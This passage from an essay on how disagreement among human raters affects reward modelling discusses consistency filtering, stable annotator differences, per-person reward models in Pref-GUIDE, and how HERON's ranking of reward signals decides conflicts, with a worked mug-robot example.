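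The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily closer to what people want. Someone who rates nearly every request at 100 is consistent, so a consistency filter may favour strict judges and remove people who make finer distinctions, along with those who answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also accept that choosing between two concrete answers, when one is clearly better, is often easier than rating something abstract.

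### Differences that last

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* that annotators differ in stable ways. They studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. Any two of the annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.31 and 0.41. A program then predicted the annotator from the label and explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time when given one item and 96.4% of the time when given an average over 50 items, compared with 25% for guessing.

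This shows that the four people were recognisable, but not that they had stable preferences. The program could have recognised them by their writing habits, such as long explanations or frequent use of "might". But their labels also differed, with one annotator choosing "neutral" more often than the others and another choosing "contradiction" more often.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) measures agreement among five annotators who looked for arguments with an unstated part. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches labelled under the same guidelines, and the paper attributes most of this variation to who labelled each batch rather than to its content. Three of the annotators agreed well with each other, while the other two agreed less with the group.

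*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) asked ten people what a robot should do in the same 1,800 scenes, such as one with a wheelchair user in a crowded tourist spot. People could choose more than one of five acceptable actions, and their choices varied widely. The study repeated 20 scenes without telling participants and gave more weight to people who answered consistently. Models predicted a person's choices better when they received part or all of that person's profile, which covered things like personality and trust in robots. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the score rose from 64.1 to 73.9 out of 100.

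The reported gain is probably an overestimate. Zhang and colleagues picked these ten people from twenty because their profiles differed most, and reported the best-performing version of the profile for each person and model. Listing more actions also makes it easier to include one the person chose. In the paper's wheelchair example, the model listed one action without the profile and three with it. Giving the model somebody else's profile would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the person.

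The findings on both sides are compatible, because a single answer can be mostly noise even when a person's average over 50 answers is distinctive. This is roughly the pattern in Chen and colleagues' data. To separate noise from differences between people, researchers need several answers from each person and a record of who gave them.

Even when two labellers disagree consistently, they may be interpreting the question differently rather than expressing different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would pass any consistency test. A clearer question might resolve the disagreement. If it didn't, a developer would have to decide whether to serve both preferences or choose between them.

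### A reward model for each person

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) keeps each person's ratings separate for most of the process. It used recordings of 50 people who had each watched an agent learn three video games and continuously rated it between −1 and 1. The ratings drifted, as people seemed to reward an agent for trying early on and to expect results later, so the same behaviour could get a high score at first and a low one afterwards.

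Ji and Chen therefore compared ratings only within windows of about five seconds. Each window contained ten short clips, which made 45 pairs. They recorded a tie if two ratings differed by less than 5% of the scale. They trained one reward model per person on these pairs, then averaged and rescaled the votes of all 50 models on each pair to get a label between 0 and 1. They trained a final reward model on those labels.

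Agents trained on the averaged votes did better than agents trained on a plain majority label in all three games. They also did better than agents trained by pooling everybody's data into one model in two games, but pooling did better in the bowling game. In the two games with a hand-written dense reward, agents trained on the votes beat agents trained on that reward. Keeping the size of the majority is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about the game score.

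Ji and Chen treat differences between people mainly as noise to reduce. They expected people with lower scores on cognitive tests to give worse feedback, and agents trained on one such person's feedback did tend to do worse. But in the vote, the 15 lowest scorers sided with the winning answer about as often as the 15 highest did. The final reward model still gives each clip a single score, so it has the limits that Siththaranjan and colleagues described. A 0.6 from this vote doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels, and some votes are guesses about clips the person never saw. But the 50 separate models still exist, so a researcher could use them to find out who disagreed, or combine them by another rule.

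### Ranking the goals once

HERON needs a person's judgement only at the start. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, have someone rank several reward signals by importance. A program then labels each pair of segments:

1. It adds up every signal over each segment.
2. It compares the two totals for the top-ranked signal. If they differ by more than a margin, the better segment gets the label. The margin is normally one standard deviation of that signal in the collected data.
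3. If the difference is within the margin, the program moves on to the next signal.
4. If no signal separates the segments, it discards the pair.

A reward model learns from these labels in the usual way. The approach is appealing because ranking "queue length" above "waiting time" is easier than assigning them weights of 0.5 and 0.25.

The method works well where such a ranking makes sense. On a simulated grid of four traffic lights, HERON policies earned more of the benchmark's reward than policies trained on weighted sums of the signals, or even directly on that reward. In code generation, HERON solved 10.2% of problems within 50 tries, compared with 9.8% for the next best method, and there was no real difference on the first try. On simulated robots, it matched training on the true reward for the ant and the pendulum but fell well short for the half-cheetah, scoring 0.62 compared with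 0.94.

In comparisons scored by automatic judges, a chat model trained with HERON beat its starting version 64.6% of the time, while the better of two models trained with weighted sums did so 57.1% of the time. The HERON model was trained with DPO and the weighted-sum models with a different algorithm, so the ranking may not explain the difference.

The ranking determines the labels whenever goals conflict. Suppose the mug robot produces three clips, and the margins are 5 centimetres for progress and 5 millilitres for spilled water.

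| Clip | Progress towards the shelf | Water spilled |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 cm | 20 ml |
| Middling | 26 cm | 10 ml |
| Careful | 22 cm | 0 ml |

If speed is ranked first, the program labels the fast clip as better than the careful one, because 8 centimetres exceeds the margin. If safety is ranked first, it labels the careful clip as better, even though the clips are the same. Whoever writes the ranking therefore decides the household's disagreement in advance, and the labels contain no record of what the other person wanted.

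The same example shows that even one person with one fixed ranking can produce labels that look as if they came from people who disagree. When speed ranks first, the fast and middling clips are within 4 centimetres of each other, so the spill decides and the middling clip wins. The careful clip beats the middling one for the same reason. But the fast clip beats the careful one, so the labels form a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce all three labels, and a reward model trained on them would score the clips equally.

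Bukharin and colleagues showed that the ranking of signals changes how the traffic lights behave as well as the labels. They kept the number of cars getting through as the top signal and tried queue length, waiting time and delay in second place. Each signal improved greatly when it moved up the ranking. When waiting time was ranked low, performance measured by the benchmark's reward became unstable. They explain that the lights may leave some cars waiting a long time. Drivers on a quiet side road would presumably have ranked the signals differently from drivers on the main road, but the lights are trained with only one ranking.

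A written ranking has an advantage over a model judge because anyone can read it and object. Bukharin and colleagues suggest randomly swapping the order of signals that are nearly equal in importance, though they leave this for later work. Researchers could take the probability of a swap from a survey. If 60% of people put speed first, about 60% of labels on pairs like the fast and careful clips would favour speed. The labels would reflect how people divide over the goals in general, but not how strongly they feel or whether they would make an exception for a particular mug.

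### Annotator bias without annotators

DIPPER labels sequences of sub-goals from sparse reward. In its ethics statement, Singh and colleagues write that working without people or human-annotated preferences means "eliminating risks related to annotator bias or personal data privacy". The privacy claim is reasonable, since the method collects nobody's preferences. The claim about annotator bias is true only in the narrow sense that no tired or careless annotator can distort the labels and no group of annotators can impose its tastes on them.

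Somebody still chose the rule, and it always ranks a quick attempt with a collision above a slower one without. An annotator who always ignored collisions would have the same bias, but among fifty annotators, that person's labels would stand out and a researcher could ask about them. A researcher can't detect the rule's bias this way because all the labels come from the rule.

Differences in what people want hardly matter when the task is to move a simulated block to a target, because few people would dispute whether the block has reached it. They would matter for a robot arm in a shared kitchen, where a person who wants lunch quickly and a person standing next to the arm may disagree about how much room it should leave.
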